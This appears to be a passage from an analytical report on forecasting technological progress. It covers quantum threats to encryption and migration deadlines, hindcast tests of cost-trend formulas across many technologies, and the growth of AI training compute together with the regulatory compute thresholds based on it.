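| *The Pinnacle Architecture*, February 2026 | about 100,000 | nearly a month | Links to as many as ten other qubits |
| Pappalardo, October 2026 | about 23,000 | 3.14 days | Cat qubits with no bit flips |

Only the first two rows are directly comparable. *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (2026), the source of Pinnacle's running time, argues that the connections in Pinnacle's design are so demanding that a larger, simpler machine may be easier to build. Pappalardo's figure assumes qubits that never suffer bit flips, which no real hardware achieves. A trend line through all four rows would therefore reflect both better methods and more optimistic assumptions about hardware.

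There is also no useful trend in the numbers quantum computers have factored. Cloudflare's *State of the post-quantum Internet in 2025* (2025) puts the record at 15, excluding demonstrations that cheated. Even on conservative estimates, it predicts that quantum computers will break RSA-2048 less than three years after they overtake ordinary computers at factoring.

### Migration dates

Three years' warning would be far too short for a change of encryption. NIST says that past changes took 10 to 20 years from the publication of a standard to full use. In August 2024, it published its first standards for post-quantum cryptography, which runs on ordinary computers but should resist attacks by quantum computers. At the usual pace, the change to post-quantum cryptography would finish between 2034 and 2044.

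NIST's final timetable, published on 27 October 2026, falls at the fast end of that range. According to Help Net Security's *NIST starts the countdown to retire quantum-vulnerable encryption* (2026), after 2030 NIST will deprecate public-key methods that quantum computers could break, so users may keep them only if they assess and accept the risk. After 2035, NIST will disallow them. In the 2024 draft, as reproduced in PQC Countdown's *NIST's Roadmap*, the 2030 date applied only to keys with 112 bits of strength, which NIST had already planned in its 2005 guidance to retire then. Stronger RSA keys had until 2035, a date that makes sense only as a precaution against quantum computers.

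The most sensitive federal systems have less time. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump Issues Executive Order to Fast-Track Post-Quantum Migration*, a June 2026 order requires them to use post-quantum methods for agreeing on keys by the end of 2030 and for digital signatures by the end of 2031. It makes sense to put key agreement first, because an attacker can record a key exchange now and break it later, but can't use a future computer to forge a signature that somebody has to accept today.

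None of these dates is a forecast of when a code-breaking quantum computer will exist. FedScoop's *Agencies have four months to finalize quantum-ready migration plans* says that nobody can predict exactly when one will, and quotes Ann Dunkin, a former chief information officer of the Department of Energy, who called the 2031 deadline "too late. Way too late." Computer Weekly's *Google targets 2029 for post-quantum cyber readiness* reports that Google chose 2029 for its migration, citing progress in hardware and error correction as well as the falling estimates for factoring.

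### What margins and replacement dates protect against

Extra bits protect against attackers with more money or faster chips than expected. A 128-bit symmetric key has 35 more bits than Lenstra and Verheul's formula requires for 2030, which makes a full search about 34 billion times as long. But that margin holds only if no attack is faster than a full search. Blaze and colleagues called the absence of such a shortcut a "rash assumption", and noted that many cryptographers would at least double the key length to be safe. Even doubling the length of an RSA key would do little against a quantum computer.

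A long key also doesn't help if an attacker can get around it. In Lenstra and Verheul's experience, nearly all failures came from badly designed systems or weak passwords. In their example, a strong key is protected by a password of nine random letters and digits. There are about 2⁵⁴ such passwords, so the key is no safer than DES.

Replacing an encryption method protects only data encrypted after the change. If a hospital sends a record under RSA in 2029 and the record must stay private for 30 years, the encryption has to hold until 2059, whatever the hospital uses from 2030. Anyone who copied the record can keep it until they can decrypt it. The hospital would have to switch before sending the record, which is why NIST wants systems with long-lived secrets to switch first.

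The new standards may also have weaknesses. In November 2026, the AI company Anthropic published a quantum algorithm, found by its unreleased Claude models, that attacks some of the mathematics behind two of them, ML-KEM and ML-DSA. Both rely on structured lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Anthropic said that the algorithm is much slower than earlier attacks at the key sizes in use, and beats them only at far larger ones. But it also said that the results "lower our long-term confidence in structured lattices" (Anews, *Anthropics AI finds weak spot in future encryption*, 2026).

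Outside cryptographers who reviewed the work expected others to improve the attack soon, though it was unclear whether improvements could ever threaten the actual standards. According to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Found A Theoretical Weakness In Quantum-Resistant Encryption*, the reviewers advised organisations to continue the migration and choose the highest security level each application can support, which would leave a margin if attacks improve gradually. They also recommended combining methods based on different mathematics, so that a sudden break in one would not expose the data. Days later, the National Security Agency told operators of national security systems to speed up their migration, and stressed that being able to replace an encryption method matters as much as its strength.

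## Testing the extrapolation on past technologies

Chip planners, export officials and cryptographers all had to guess how closely computing would keep to its past trend. Readers who doubted Lenstra and Verheul's doubling time, for example, could only try another. Researchers can estimate the likely error from the records of older technologies. In a hindcast, they take the data up to some past year, forecast the years after it, and compare the forecast with what happened. Repeating this for many technologies and starting years shows them how large the errors usually are and how fast they grow.

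### Six formulas for falling costs

In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013), Nagy, Farmer and colleagues collected yearly costs and production figures for 62 technologies, including transistors, solar power, beer and many chemicals. Each record covered 10 to 39 consecutive years. They calculated the inflation-adjusted cost per unit and tested six formulas that other researchers had proposed.

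| Formula | What the cost depends on |
|---|---|
| Time trend | The date |
| Wright | Cumulative production, the total number of units ever made |
| Wright, lagged | Cumulative production up to the year before |
| Goddard | Production in the current year |
| Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen | Current production and earlier cumulative production |
| Nordhaus | The date and cumulative production |

The time trend is a broad version of Moore's Law, in which cost falls by a fixed percentage every year:

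cost = B × e^(−at)

Here B is a constant, t is time and a is the yearly rate of decline. Wright's law is older than Moore's. Theodore Wright proposed it in 1936 after studying the cost of aeroplanes:

cost = B × x^(−w)

Here x is cumulative production, and each doubling of x cuts the cost by the same share, 1 − 2^(−w). If w is 0.32, each doubling makes the product 20% cheaper. A common explanation is that people learn by making things. In Goddard's formula, the cost falls because of economies of scale instead.

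Nagy and his colleagues fitted each formula to the data before a given year and used it to forecast later costs. They soon dropped Nordhaus's formula, which fitted past data well but made large, erratic forecasting errors. Because it fitted two causes to a short record, it was fitting noise. They compared 37,745 forecasts from the other five formulas with the actual costs.

Wright's law did best, with the time trend close behind. The choice of formula made little difference, since errors varied about ten times as much between technologies as between formulas. *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (Tsai, Berleant and colleagues, 2023), a review of 25 studies of trend extrapolation, also notes that forecasters have not agreed on a best method.

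Nagy and colleagues estimate that the square root of the logarithm of the error grows by about 2.5% a year. Their results imply that a typical 10-year cost forecast is wrong by a factor of about 1.5, and a typical 20-year forecast by a factor of nearly 3.

### Why Wright's law and the time trend agree

Wright's law and the time trend suggest different policies. If cost depends on the date, a government that wants a cheaper product should wait, but if cost depends on cumulative production, the government can bring the price down sooner by buying some units.

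The two are hard to tell apart because production usually grows exponentially too. Suppose cumulative production grows at a steady rate g, so that x = A × e^(gt). Putting this into Wright's law gives

cost = B × A^(−w) × e^(−wgt)

which is a time trend with a yearly rate of decline equal to w × g. Solar modules, the panels that turn sunlight into electricity, show how closely this can hold. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, estimate w at 0.380 and g at 0.318 a year. Their product is 0.121, and the yearly rate of decline measured directly from prices is also 0.121. In other words, cumulative production doubled about every 2.2 years, each doubling took 23% off the price, and the price therefore fell by about 11% a year.

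Cumulative production also grows more smoothly than yearly production, because one good or bad year changes a running total very little. Lafond and his colleagues show that when production grows by about 10% a year, the growth of the total fluctuates less than a quarter as much as the growth of yearly production. Even an industry with erratic output can therefore have a total that grows at a nearly steady rate.

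They tested both formulas on 51 technologies. When they used Wright's law to forecast the cost in a later year, they supplied the amount that manufacturers had actually produced by then, a considerable advantage because no real forecaster could have known it. Wright's law still did only slightly better than the time trend, and the two usually missed in the same direction. For an official who expects production to keep growing as before, the time trend is simpler and almost as accurate.

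This doesn't settle whether buying more of a product makes it cheaper. Costs fall as production grows, but this may be partly because lower prices lead people to buy more. The best test would be a technology whose production fell sharply for some years, and the data contain hardly any. Forecasters using Wright's law must also decide whose production to count. *The structure of technological learning*, a study of machines that split water to make hydrogen, compares forecasts that treat all the world's production as shared experience with others that separate it by region or type of machine. It reports that these choices can change the forecast materially even when the assumed learning rate stays the same.

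### A formula for the size of the error

A planner needs to know how wrong a forecast might be before the outcome arrives. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, derived a formula for this and tested it on 53 technologies. They model the logarithm of cost, y, as a random walk with drift:

y(this year) = y(last year) + μ + n

The drift μ is the average yearly change in cost. The shock n is a random amount with an average of zero and a standard deviation of K, the technology's yearly volatility. Small values of these can be read roughly as percentages. A drift of −0.10 means that the cost falls by about 10% a year on average, and a volatility of 0.15 means that the change in a typical year differs from that average by about 15 percentage points.

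This differs from drawing a straight line through the data. In the straight-line model, a bad year is a temporary departure and the cost soon returns to the line. In a random walk, the cost continues from wherever the bad year left it. Farmer and Lafond therefore start each forecast at the latest known cost and extend it at the average rate of the last m yearly changes. If K is known, the variance of the error T years ahead, in logarithms, is

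K² × (T + T²/m)

The first term, T, comes from future shocks. Each year adds an independent shock with variance K², so T years add a variance of T × K², which better data cannot reduce.

The second term, T²/m, comes from not knowing the true drift, which is estimated by averaging m yearly changes. That average has a variance of K²/m. An error in the yearly rate accumulates, so after T years it is T times as large and its variance is T² times as large. The two terms are equal when T equals m. When a forecast looks further ahead than the record goes back, uncertainty about the rate of progress therefore adds more to its variance than future shocks do.

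| Yearly changes used (m) | Variance after 5 years | After 10 years | After 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 K² | 30 K² | 100 K² |
| 10 | 7.5 K² | 20 K² | 60 K² |
| 20 | 6.25 K² | 15 K² | 40 K² |

With ten changes, for example, the variance is K² × (5 + 25/10), or 7.5 K², after five years and K² × (10 + 100/10), or 20 K², after ten. With five changes, the ten-year variance rises to K² × (10 + 100/5), or 30 K².

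The forecaster also has to estimate K from the same few years. This raises the expected squared error, measured in units of the estimated K², by a further factor of (m − 1)/(m − 3), which is 2 when m is 5 and about 1.3 when m is 10.

Good and bad years also tend to come in runs. One reason is that many of the yearly figures are averages over the year, so a price rise in the autumn affects two of them. Farmer and Lafond allow for this by letting part of each shock, a fraction θ, carry over into the next year. A run of bad years moves the cost further than the same number of scattered ones. Over long periods, this multiplies the variance by roughly

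(1 + θ)² / (1 + θ²)

When θ is 0.63, the value that best matched the real errors, the multiplier is about 1.9. The full formula also has some smaller terms. With ten changes and a ten-year forecast, it gives about 35 K² instead of 20 K².

The next table applies the full formula to five of the technologies. It uses Farmer and Lafond's estimates of drift and volatility, and assumes ten past changes and a known K. Multiplying and dividing the forecast by the factor in the last column gives the range that should contain the actual cost with 95% probability.

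| Technology | Volatility K | Expected fall in cost over ten years | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors | 0.24 | 148-fold | 16 times either way |
| DRAM (computer memory) | 0.38 | 90-fold | 84 times either way |
| Solar modules | 0.15 | 2.7-fold | 5.7 times either way |
| Wind turbines in Denmark | 0.05 | 1.5-fold | 1.8 times either way |
| Milk in the US | 0.02 | 1.2-fold | 1.3 times either way |

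The range for transistors is very wide, but even at its upper end the cost falls about ninefold in a decade. For solar modules, the range is wider than the expected fall, so an increase is quite possible. A planner can therefore be more confident of a price drop for transistors than for solar modules, despite knowing less about the exact price of a transistor.

A factor of 16 in cost is four halvings. The cost of a transistor halved about every 17 months, so it could reach a given level more than five years earlier or later than forecast. Choosing between the 18-month and 24-month versions of Moore's Law moved the nuclear laboratories' date by about the same amount.

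Across the 53 technologies, faster improvement usually came with higher volatility. Farmer and Lafond do not know why. Transistors were less volatile than this pattern would suggest, since a technology improving that fast would normally have had a volatility of about 0.4. Moore's Law was unusual for its steadiness as well as its speed, so planners should not assume that another fast trend will be as regular.

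### How well the formula predicted the real errors

Farmer and Lafond made 6,391 forecasts of up to 20 years ahead, each from six years of data. Without the correction for runs of good and bad years, the formula predicted squared errors about half as large as the real ones. With the correction (θ = 0.63), it matched them well for almost every forecast length from one to 20 years, although the errors one and two years ahead were somewhat larger than predicted. The spread of errors also had the expected shape.

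This is not a fully independent test, because they chose θ = 0.63 to fit the errors. When they instead estimated θ from each technology's own record and averaged the results, they got 0.25, which predicted errors that were too small. Still, a single value of θ fit the errors at 20 different distances, which was not guaranteed.

Forecast errors kept shrinking as Farmer and Lafond used longer records, raising m from 4 to 16. The errors shrank roughly as the formula predicts for technologies whose underlying rates stay constant. If those rates had often changed, old data would have made the forecasts worse. This supports using the longest record available, but the records for AI trends are short.

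There is less evidence for long-range forecasts. The 6,391 forecasts overlap heavily, since a forecast made in 1980 shares most of its data with one made in 1981. The formula needs 26 years of data to test a 20-year forecast, and only nine of the 53 technologies have that much. Beyond about 11 years, progress tended to be slower than forecast. This would happen if some of the costs were following S-shaped curves, but there are too few data to be sure.

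### Solar power and the experts

The price of solar modules fell from $256 a watt in 1956 to $0.82 in 2013. Adjusted for inflation, it fell by a factor of about 2,330. Over the same period nuclear electricity in the US became two or three times as expensive, while the price of coal has shown no long-term trend in 150 years. From data up to 2013, Farmer and Lafond forecast that modules would continue to get about 10% cheaper each year, and gave a 5% chance that they would cost as much in 2030 as in 2013. Their formula implies a middle forecast of about 15 cents a watt for 2030, with a 95% range from 2 cents to $1.13.

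The price of solar modules has fallen faster than the formula's middle forecast, which was 27 cents a watt for 2024. By then, Chinese manufacturers were selling modules for about 10 cents a watt, some of them at a loss. That price was inside the formula's 95% range, but near the bottom.

*Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (Meng, Way and colleagues, 2021) tested past forecasts for six energy technologies against actual costs in 2019. Some forecasts came from elicitations, in which researchers ask specialists for a likely range of future costs. The others came from applying Wright's law or the time trend to the data available at the time. The trend-based ranges contained the actual cost much more often than the experts' ranges did, and had middle values closer to it.

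Rupert Way, who co-wrote the study, and other colleagues later collected 2,905 projections of how fast the cost of complete solar power systems would fall between 2010 and 2020. The average was 2.6% a year, and none was above 6%. Costs actually fell by about 15% a year. Farmer and Lafond's rate of 10% a year, which is for modules only, would also have been too low, but by much less.

Experts' ranges are often too narrow. *A strategy to improve expert technology forecasts* (Savage, Davis and colleagues, 2021) reports that past reviews found many expert forecasts inaccurate and often seriously overconfident. A specialist can usually name the next few improvements in a technology but may give too little weight to those nobody has thought of yet. The past trend includes the effect of earlier improvements that were also unforeseen.

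Experts may do better when researchers instead ask them how complex a technology's design is and how much it must be adapted for each customer. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes how to use these ratings to project costs for products too new to have a cost record. Researchers look up how fast costs fell for older technologies with similar ratings. In tests on solar panels, onshore wind and concentrated solar power, between 83% and 100% of the projected cost ranges overlapped with actual costs.

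The comparison with 2019 does not show that the trend is always better. Every method, including the two trends, underestimated progress in almost all of the six technologies. Meng and colleagues think the likely cause was a change across the whole energy sector, as governments and markets began to favour clean technologies. The six outcomes are therefore not independent. A co-author notes in CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change* that the study covers a single period and a group of related technologies. The same trends might have looked too optimistic for six technologies in which governments had lost interest.

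Solar power also provides an example of a trend that failed. Besides forecasting its cost, Farmer and Lafond extended the growth in solar energy and found that it could supply 20% of the world's energy consumption by 2027. They contrasted this with an optimistic scenario from the International Energy Agency, which advises governments. In that scenario, solar panels would generate 16% of electricity in 2050. By 2024, solar already generated about 7% of the world's electricity, so the agency's figure looks low. But that was only between 1% and 2% of all the energy people use, which leaves the 20% forecast far out of reach. Farmer and Lafond had warned that production was more likely than cost to depart from an exponential trend, and they gave no error range for the 20% forecast.

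### Genome sequencing, where the trend broke

The US National Human Genome Research Institute tracks the cost of sequencing a human genome, or reading all of its DNA, at the laboratories it funds. The cost fell fairly steadily from about $95 million in September 2001 to about $7.1 million in October 2007, halving about every 19 months, which is close to the popular version of Moore's Law.

In October 2008, sequencing a human genome cost about $340,000. A forecaster who had extended the trend from 2007 would have expected $4.6 million. The gap was proportionally larger by October 2013, when the forecast would have been about $540,000 and the actual cost was about $5,100.

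A forecaster using Farmer and Lafond's formula in 2007 would not have anticipated this. Between 2001 and 2007, the yearly volatility was only about 0.18. Even with the correction for correlated shocks and an allowance for the short record, that gives a 95% range for 2013 from about one-eighth of the forecast to eight times the forecast. The actual cost was more than 100 times lower than the forecast. Over the whole period to 2013, the volatility was 0.83, the highest of any technology in their data, but a forecaster in 2007 could not have measured it. The formula estimates future volatility from past volatility, so a steady record produces a narrow range.

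The cause was a change of method. Around the start of 2008, the laboratories switched from an improved version of a 1970s technique to machines that read millions of short pieces of DNA at the same time. Companies had been selling such machines since 2005, so a specialist, unlike someone extrapolating the trend, could have expected a sharp fall, although probably not its size.

The new trend did not last either. From 2007 to 2011, the cost fell more than fivefold a year. Anyone who extended that rate from October 2011, when sequencing a genome cost about $7,700, would have expected to pay $46 three years later. The actual cost was about $5,700. Within seven years, the same method produced one forecast that was 100 times too high and another that was more than 100 times too low.

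Farmer and Lafond included genome sequencing and several other technologies whose trends changed abruptly, so the average errors they report already reflect some breaks. An official who plans for many technologies can use those averages to estimate roughly how often forecasts will go wrong. But an average over 53 technologies is a poor guide to any one of them, so an official whose programme depends on a single technology also needs to ask whether a different way of doing the same job is about to replace it.

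### Which technologies have records

All of these tests use technologies that somebody thought worth tracking for years. Researchers and companies tend to keep records of products that succeed, and a product that stops improving may disappear from the market and the data. *Functional performance improvement data and patent sets for 30 technology domains* says that the people who compiled most of its data searched for "long series of performance data points". Lafond and his colleagues took most of their data from earlier publications about falling costs, and say that it probably has a "strong sample bias".

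Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and removed 13 that showed no statistically significant improvement. The 13 included crude oil, corn, gas-fired power and nuclear electricity. The cost of nuclear electricity rose by about 14% a year in their data. This filter used each technology's whole record, including the years that the hindcasts were supposed to predict, so a real forecaster could not have applied it. In the 1960s, many officials expected nuclear power to become cheap, and for decades expert forecasts of its cost in the US were too low by about a factor of three.

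The mix of technologies is also uneven, since 39 of the 53 that remained are chemicals, plastics or metals and only four are electronic hardware. Many of the chemical records come from a 1972 Boston Consulting Group book, so they end just before the 1973 oil crisis raised the cost of making plastics. The hindcasts therefore don't cover what happened to those products afterwards.

Farmer and Lafond repeated their analysis many times, each time with a random half of the technologies, and the pattern of errors barely changed. This shows that no small group of technologies was responsible for the result. The test can't detect selection bias in the dataset, because any such bias would also be present in each half.

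They also argue that their data make forecasting look harder than it is. Televisions, for instance, became much better, but the records count each one as the same unit, which adds noise to the trend. They expect smaller errors with cleaner data. That may well be right for technologies that do improve, but selection affects the separate question of whether a technology that has improved for a few years belongs to that group.

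### Costs and what they leave out

The hindcasts support using a trend to forecast the cost of a well-defined unit when the technology has already been improving for some time and the forecast period is not much longer than the technology's record. They also support giving the forecast as a wide range. Under those conditions, a simple trend does about as well as more elaborate formulas and has often done better than experts.

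Both research groups studied costs so they could compare very different products. Farmer and Lafond could put milk, transistors and solar modules on the same chart because each has a price per unit, and a 10% fall in price means the same thing for all of them. Their performance has no common scale. A computer has a speed, a memory and a size, and buyers value each to a different degree. Nagy and colleagues accept that this makes unit cost a crude measure, and that even the unit can change, since a transistor on a modern chip performs quite differently from an early one sold separately.

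A cost forecast therefore covers only part of what many planners want to know. Besides fast computers, the nuclear laboratories needed better programs and a better understanding of turbulence, and neither had a price trend to extend. Similarly, the cost of reading a genome fell by a factor of nearly 19,000 between 2001 and 2013, which allowed scientists to read far more genomes. But planners could not have predicted from that trend how soon doctors would know what most of the differences between genomes mean.

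## Computing power used to train AI, and the legal thresholds set on it

Training compute is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) used to train an AI model. It is closer to the quantities in the earlier cases than anything else researchers have tried to forecast in AI, because it has a fixed unit and a record going back to the 1950s. Since 2023, lawmakers have used it to decide which AI models to regulate. But it measures what goes into a model rather than what the model can do, and developers can stop paying for more of it.

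### Estimating training compute

Most modern AI models are neural networks, programs whose output depends on millions or billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. During training, a computer processes examples and adjusts the parameters to reduce the model's errors. Developers seldom publish how many operations training took, so researchers estimate it. OpenAI's 2018 analysis *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* used two estimation methods and tried both on AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition system.

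One method counts operations. AlexNet needed about 0.75 billion multiply-and-add steps to process an image, and each step is two operations. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about twice as much computing again, which triples the total. The computer went through 1.2 million images 90 times:

1.2 million × 90 × 0.75 billion × 2 × 3 ≈ 4.9 × 10¹⁷ FLOP

The other method multiplies the hardware's speed by the training time. AlexNet trained for five to six days on two graphics processors, each with a peak speed of 1.58 teraFLOP/s. OpenAI assumed that they ran at a third of that speed, which gives about 5.0 × 10¹⁷ FLOP.

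For language models, counting operations usually comes down to a simple formula:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

A token is a word or part of a word. OpenAI's GPT-3, a language model from 2020, has 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, so its training took about 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion = 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP. The 6 is the same 2 × 3 as before.

When a developer keeps these figures secret, researchers have to guess more. Epoch AI estimates that large training runs typically reach 30% to 50% of peak speed, so an estimate can vary by a factor of 1.7 depending on the share assumed. The nuclear laboratories' programs ran at between 0.5% and 15% of peak. OpenAI aimed for estimates accurate to within a factor of two or three for systems since 2012, and within a factor of ten for older ones.

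Researchers also have to decide what counts as training. OpenAI found that the largest training runs had grown 300,000-fold between AlexNet and AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. A later table from Epoch AI lists AlphaGo Zero at 6.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP, only about 1,400 times AlexNet's total. The gap probably arises because OpenAI's figure includes the computing AlphaGo Zero used to play its practice games, and Epoch AI's does not.

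### A break in the trend

Training compute grew at about the pace of Moore's Law for half a century and then much faster.

| Estimate | Period | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1959 to 2012 | about 2 years | 1.4 times |
| OpenAI | 2012 to 2018 | 3.4 months | 11.5 times |
| *Compute Trends Across Three Eras* | before about 2010 | 17 to 29 months | 1.3 to 1.6 times |
| *Compute Trends Across Three Eras* | about 2010 to 2022 | 4 to 9 months | 2.5 to 8 times |
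| Epoch AI | since 2020 | 5.2 months | 5 times |

The middle rows come from *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (2022), in which Sevilla and colleagues examined 121 systems from 1952 to 2022. They found no sudden jump, and dating the break to 2010 or 2012 made little difference to their results. The last row, from Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), covers only the largest language models.

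All three sources report that growth accelerated, but they give different rates for the faster period. Over five years, computing power would grow about 200,000-fold at OpenAI's doubling time and about 3,000-fold at Epoch AI's. OpenAI based its figure on less than six years of data, and the result depended heavily on a few very large training runs. If AlphaGo Zero used as little computing as Epoch AI's table suggests, the doubling time between AlexNet and AlphaGo Zero was nearly six months rather than 3.4.

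### What drove the growth

A developer can increase training compute by using more chips, using faster chips or training for longer. Epoch AI measured how quickly each factor had grown since 2018 among the models with the most training compute. Because the three factors multiply together, each one's share in the table is based on the logarithm of its growth.

| Source of growth | Growth per year | Share of the growth |
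|---|---|---|
| More chips | 1.69 times | about 40% |
| Longer training | 1.53 times | about 33% |
| Faster chips | 1.41 times | about 27% |

Using more chips for longer costs more, and newer chips are also more expensive. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of the largest training runs has grown 3.5-fold a year, while their compute has grown fivefold. The amount of computing per dollar has therefore grown about 1.4-fold a year. By the same logarithmic measure, spending accounts for nearly four-fifths of the growth in compute.

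If budgets had stayed flat, training compute would have kept doubling about every two years, as it did before 2010. It grew faster mostly because developers were willing to spend more. ASCI also got ahead of Moore's Law by spending more, but most of its lead came from two jumps, while AI developers have had to increase their spending every year to stay on the faster trend.

Developers cannot keep increasing their spending on training at this rate indefinitely. Training Grok 4, a 2025 model from Elon Musk's company xAI, cost around $500 million. If costs keep growing by 3.5 times a year, a leading training run will cost about $21 billion in mid-2028 and $260 billion in mid-2030. Spending showed little sign of slowing in 2026, when OpenAI had committed about $50 billion to computing for all purposes, roughly three times its 2025 budget according to Epoch AI.

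The supply of chips may slow growth in training compute before a lack of money does. The total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows about 2.5 times a year. The leading developers have grown faster than that by taking a larger share of the world's chips, but Epoch AI points out that within a few years their share may be so large that their growth depends on total production. At 2.5 times a year, a tenfold increase takes two and a half years, compared with less than a year and a half at the current rate.

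Training runs can't keep getting longer either. Suppose a developer wants to release a model on a fixed date. Starting earlier gives a longer run but commits the developer to older chips and methods. If chips and methods together improve at a continuous rate g, the useful computing from a run of length T is proportional to

T × e^(−gT)

This is largest when T is 1/g. Epoch AI assumes that methods improve threefold a year and price-performance 1.35-fold, or about fourfold together, so g is about 1.4 a year and the best length is 8.6 months. It expects the largest language models to reach this limit around May 2027, with a 90% range from August 2025 to September 2029. Growth would then slow unless developers added chips faster.

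### The forecast that the trend would become unaffordable

Carey questioned in *Interpreting AI compute trends* (2018) whether training runs could keep growing so fast. *AI and Compute* (Lohn and Musser, 2022), written for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research centre at Georgetown University, projected OpenAI's 3.4-month doubling time forward to estimate when that growth would have to slow.

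They measured training in petaFLOP/s-days, the work that a computer running at one petaFLOP/s does in a day, and calculated that each cost about $450 at Google's prices. To stay on the trend, a model at the end of 2021 would have needed just over a million petaFLOP/s-days, at a cost of more than $450 million. The cost would match that of the search for the Higgs boson, about $13 billion, by May 2023 and exceed annual US GDP by June 2026.

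Even if the computing a dollar buys doubled every two years, training would still cost more than US GDP by May 2027. Lohn and Musser also estimated that by the end of 2025 a single model would need every AI chip in every data centre for three years, and that having ten times as many chips would delay this by only a year. They concluded that the trend would break within two or three years at the latest, and might already have broken. GPT-3 had used about 3,600 petaFLOP/s-days, whereas a model on the trend would have used 20,000.

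They were right that OpenAI's trend could not last. By July 2025, it would have required a model trained with more than five billion petaFLOP/s-days of compute. Grok 4, released that month, used about 5.8 million, roughly a thousandth as much. Still, that was about 1,600 times as much as GPT-3 had used five years earlier, which means training compute grew by an average factor of 4.2 a year.

The CSET calculation showed that one growth rate was unaffordable but could not show what rate would replace it. Lohn and Musser expected progress to rely more on better methods and specialised applications, and advised governments to emphasise attracting researchers over outspending rivals on computing. The following year, OpenAI released GPT-4, which used nearly 70 times as much training compute as GPT-3. A government that had taken "unsustainable" to mean growth was about to stop would have been unprepared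 for GPT-4.

Some of what they expected did happen later. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-5, released in August 2025, with less computing than GPT-4.5, released that February. Each earlier full generation of GPT had used about 100 times as much as the one before. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, GPT-5 would have needed 10²⁷ FLOP of pre-training, the stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text, to continue that pattern.

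OpenAI instead put more effort into post-training, which improves a model's behaviour and skills after pre-training. Until about September 2024, developers typically used 100 times as much computing for pre-training as for post-training. They then began using new methods to train models to reason through a problem before answering. Epoch AI roughly estimates that these methods let a developer get the same performance with a tenth of the pre-training. Applying them to a model as large as GPT-4.5 would have taken more time, data and experiments than OpenAI could manage while competing with other companies.

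Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's total spending on computing for research and development still rose, from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, with much of it going to experiments. The best models were also no longer necessarily the largest. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most leading models used less than three times its training compute, whereas fivefold yearly growth would have meant more than 50 times as much.

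Epoch AI expected GPT-6 to use more training compute than GPT-4.5. Reliable public figures for the leading closed models of 2026 seem to be missing, so it is hard to check this or to tell whether the trend has continued. Outsiders can't count the operations in a company's training run the way Moore could count the components on a competitor's chip. In September 2026, a summary by Epoch AI still listed Grok 4's training run as the largest known, though parts of the summary were out of date.

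### Thresholds in law

In October 2023, President Biden issued an executive order that required developers to tell the government about any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act and New York's RAISE Act, both signed in 2025, use the 10²⁶ threshold from Biden's order.

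| Rule | Threshold | Main duties | Who can change the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order (revoked) | 10²⁶ | Report training plans and safety tests | Secretary of Commerce |
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | Test the model, reduce risks, report serious incidents | European Commission, unless Parliament or the member states object |
| California | 10²⁶ | Publish safety information, report incidents | State legislature, with yearly advice from a state agency |
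| New York | 10²⁶ | Similar to California's | State legislature |

Lawmakers based both thresholds on existing models. The Commission explained that 10²⁵ covered the most advanced models of the time, GPT-4 and probably Google's Gemini. The American threshold was nearly five times GPT-4's estimated 2.1 × 10²⁵, so the order would apply only to a later generation. Neither threshold came from evidence that models become dangerous at that level. Export officials had similarly matched their MTOPS limits to particular computers on the market.

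The gap between the two thresholds is smaller than it looks. At fivefold yearly growth, the largest models go from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ FLOP in

log(10) / log(5) ≈ 1.4 years

Epoch AI's table lists three models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2023 and 21 by September 2025. Three of those 21 were above 10²⁶. The true numbers are probably higher, since the table leaves out models for which Epoch AI has no estimate, such as GPT-5.

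Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects about 30 notable models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. The 2030 figure assumes that someone builds a $200 billion training cluster by then. It falls to 61 if investment levels off at $30 billion and rises to 528 if investment reaches $1 trillion. Even 61 is a large number for a rule aimed at a few exceptional models, so regulators will have to supervise many more models or keep raising the threshold.

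### How better methods weaken a threshold

Raising the threshold creates another problem, because better algorithms keep reducing the computing needed for a given result. OpenAI found that the computing needed to reach one standard level of performance in image recognition halved every 17 months. In translation, a newer design matched one from three years earlier with 1/61 of the training compute.

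The computing power needed to train a language model to a given level of performance falls each year, but estimates of the rate vary widely. Epoch AI uses a threefold reduction per year, with a range of two to six. Aaron Scher, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, calculated in late 2025 that the reduction might be as high as 60-fold per year for matching a level that another model has already reached. Developers who are catching up can copy published methods and train on a stronger model's output, so their computing needs may fall faster than those of the developer who reached that level first.

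The table shows how long it takes at each rate until a result that needed 10²⁵ FLOP needs only 10²⁴.

| Algorithmic progress per year | Time until a tenth of the computing is enough |
|---|---|
| 3 times | 2.1 years |
| 6 times | 1.3 years |
| 60 times | 0.6 years |

Cryptographers faced a similar problem when better factoring methods made RSA keys easier to break, and they responded by making the keys longer. For AI, how the threshold should change depends on the purpose of the rule. A threshold meant to single out the largest models must rise fivefold a year. One meant to cover every model that can do what GPT-4 could do in 2023 must fall by a factor of at least three a year. If both started at the same level, they would differ by a factor of at least 225 after two years.

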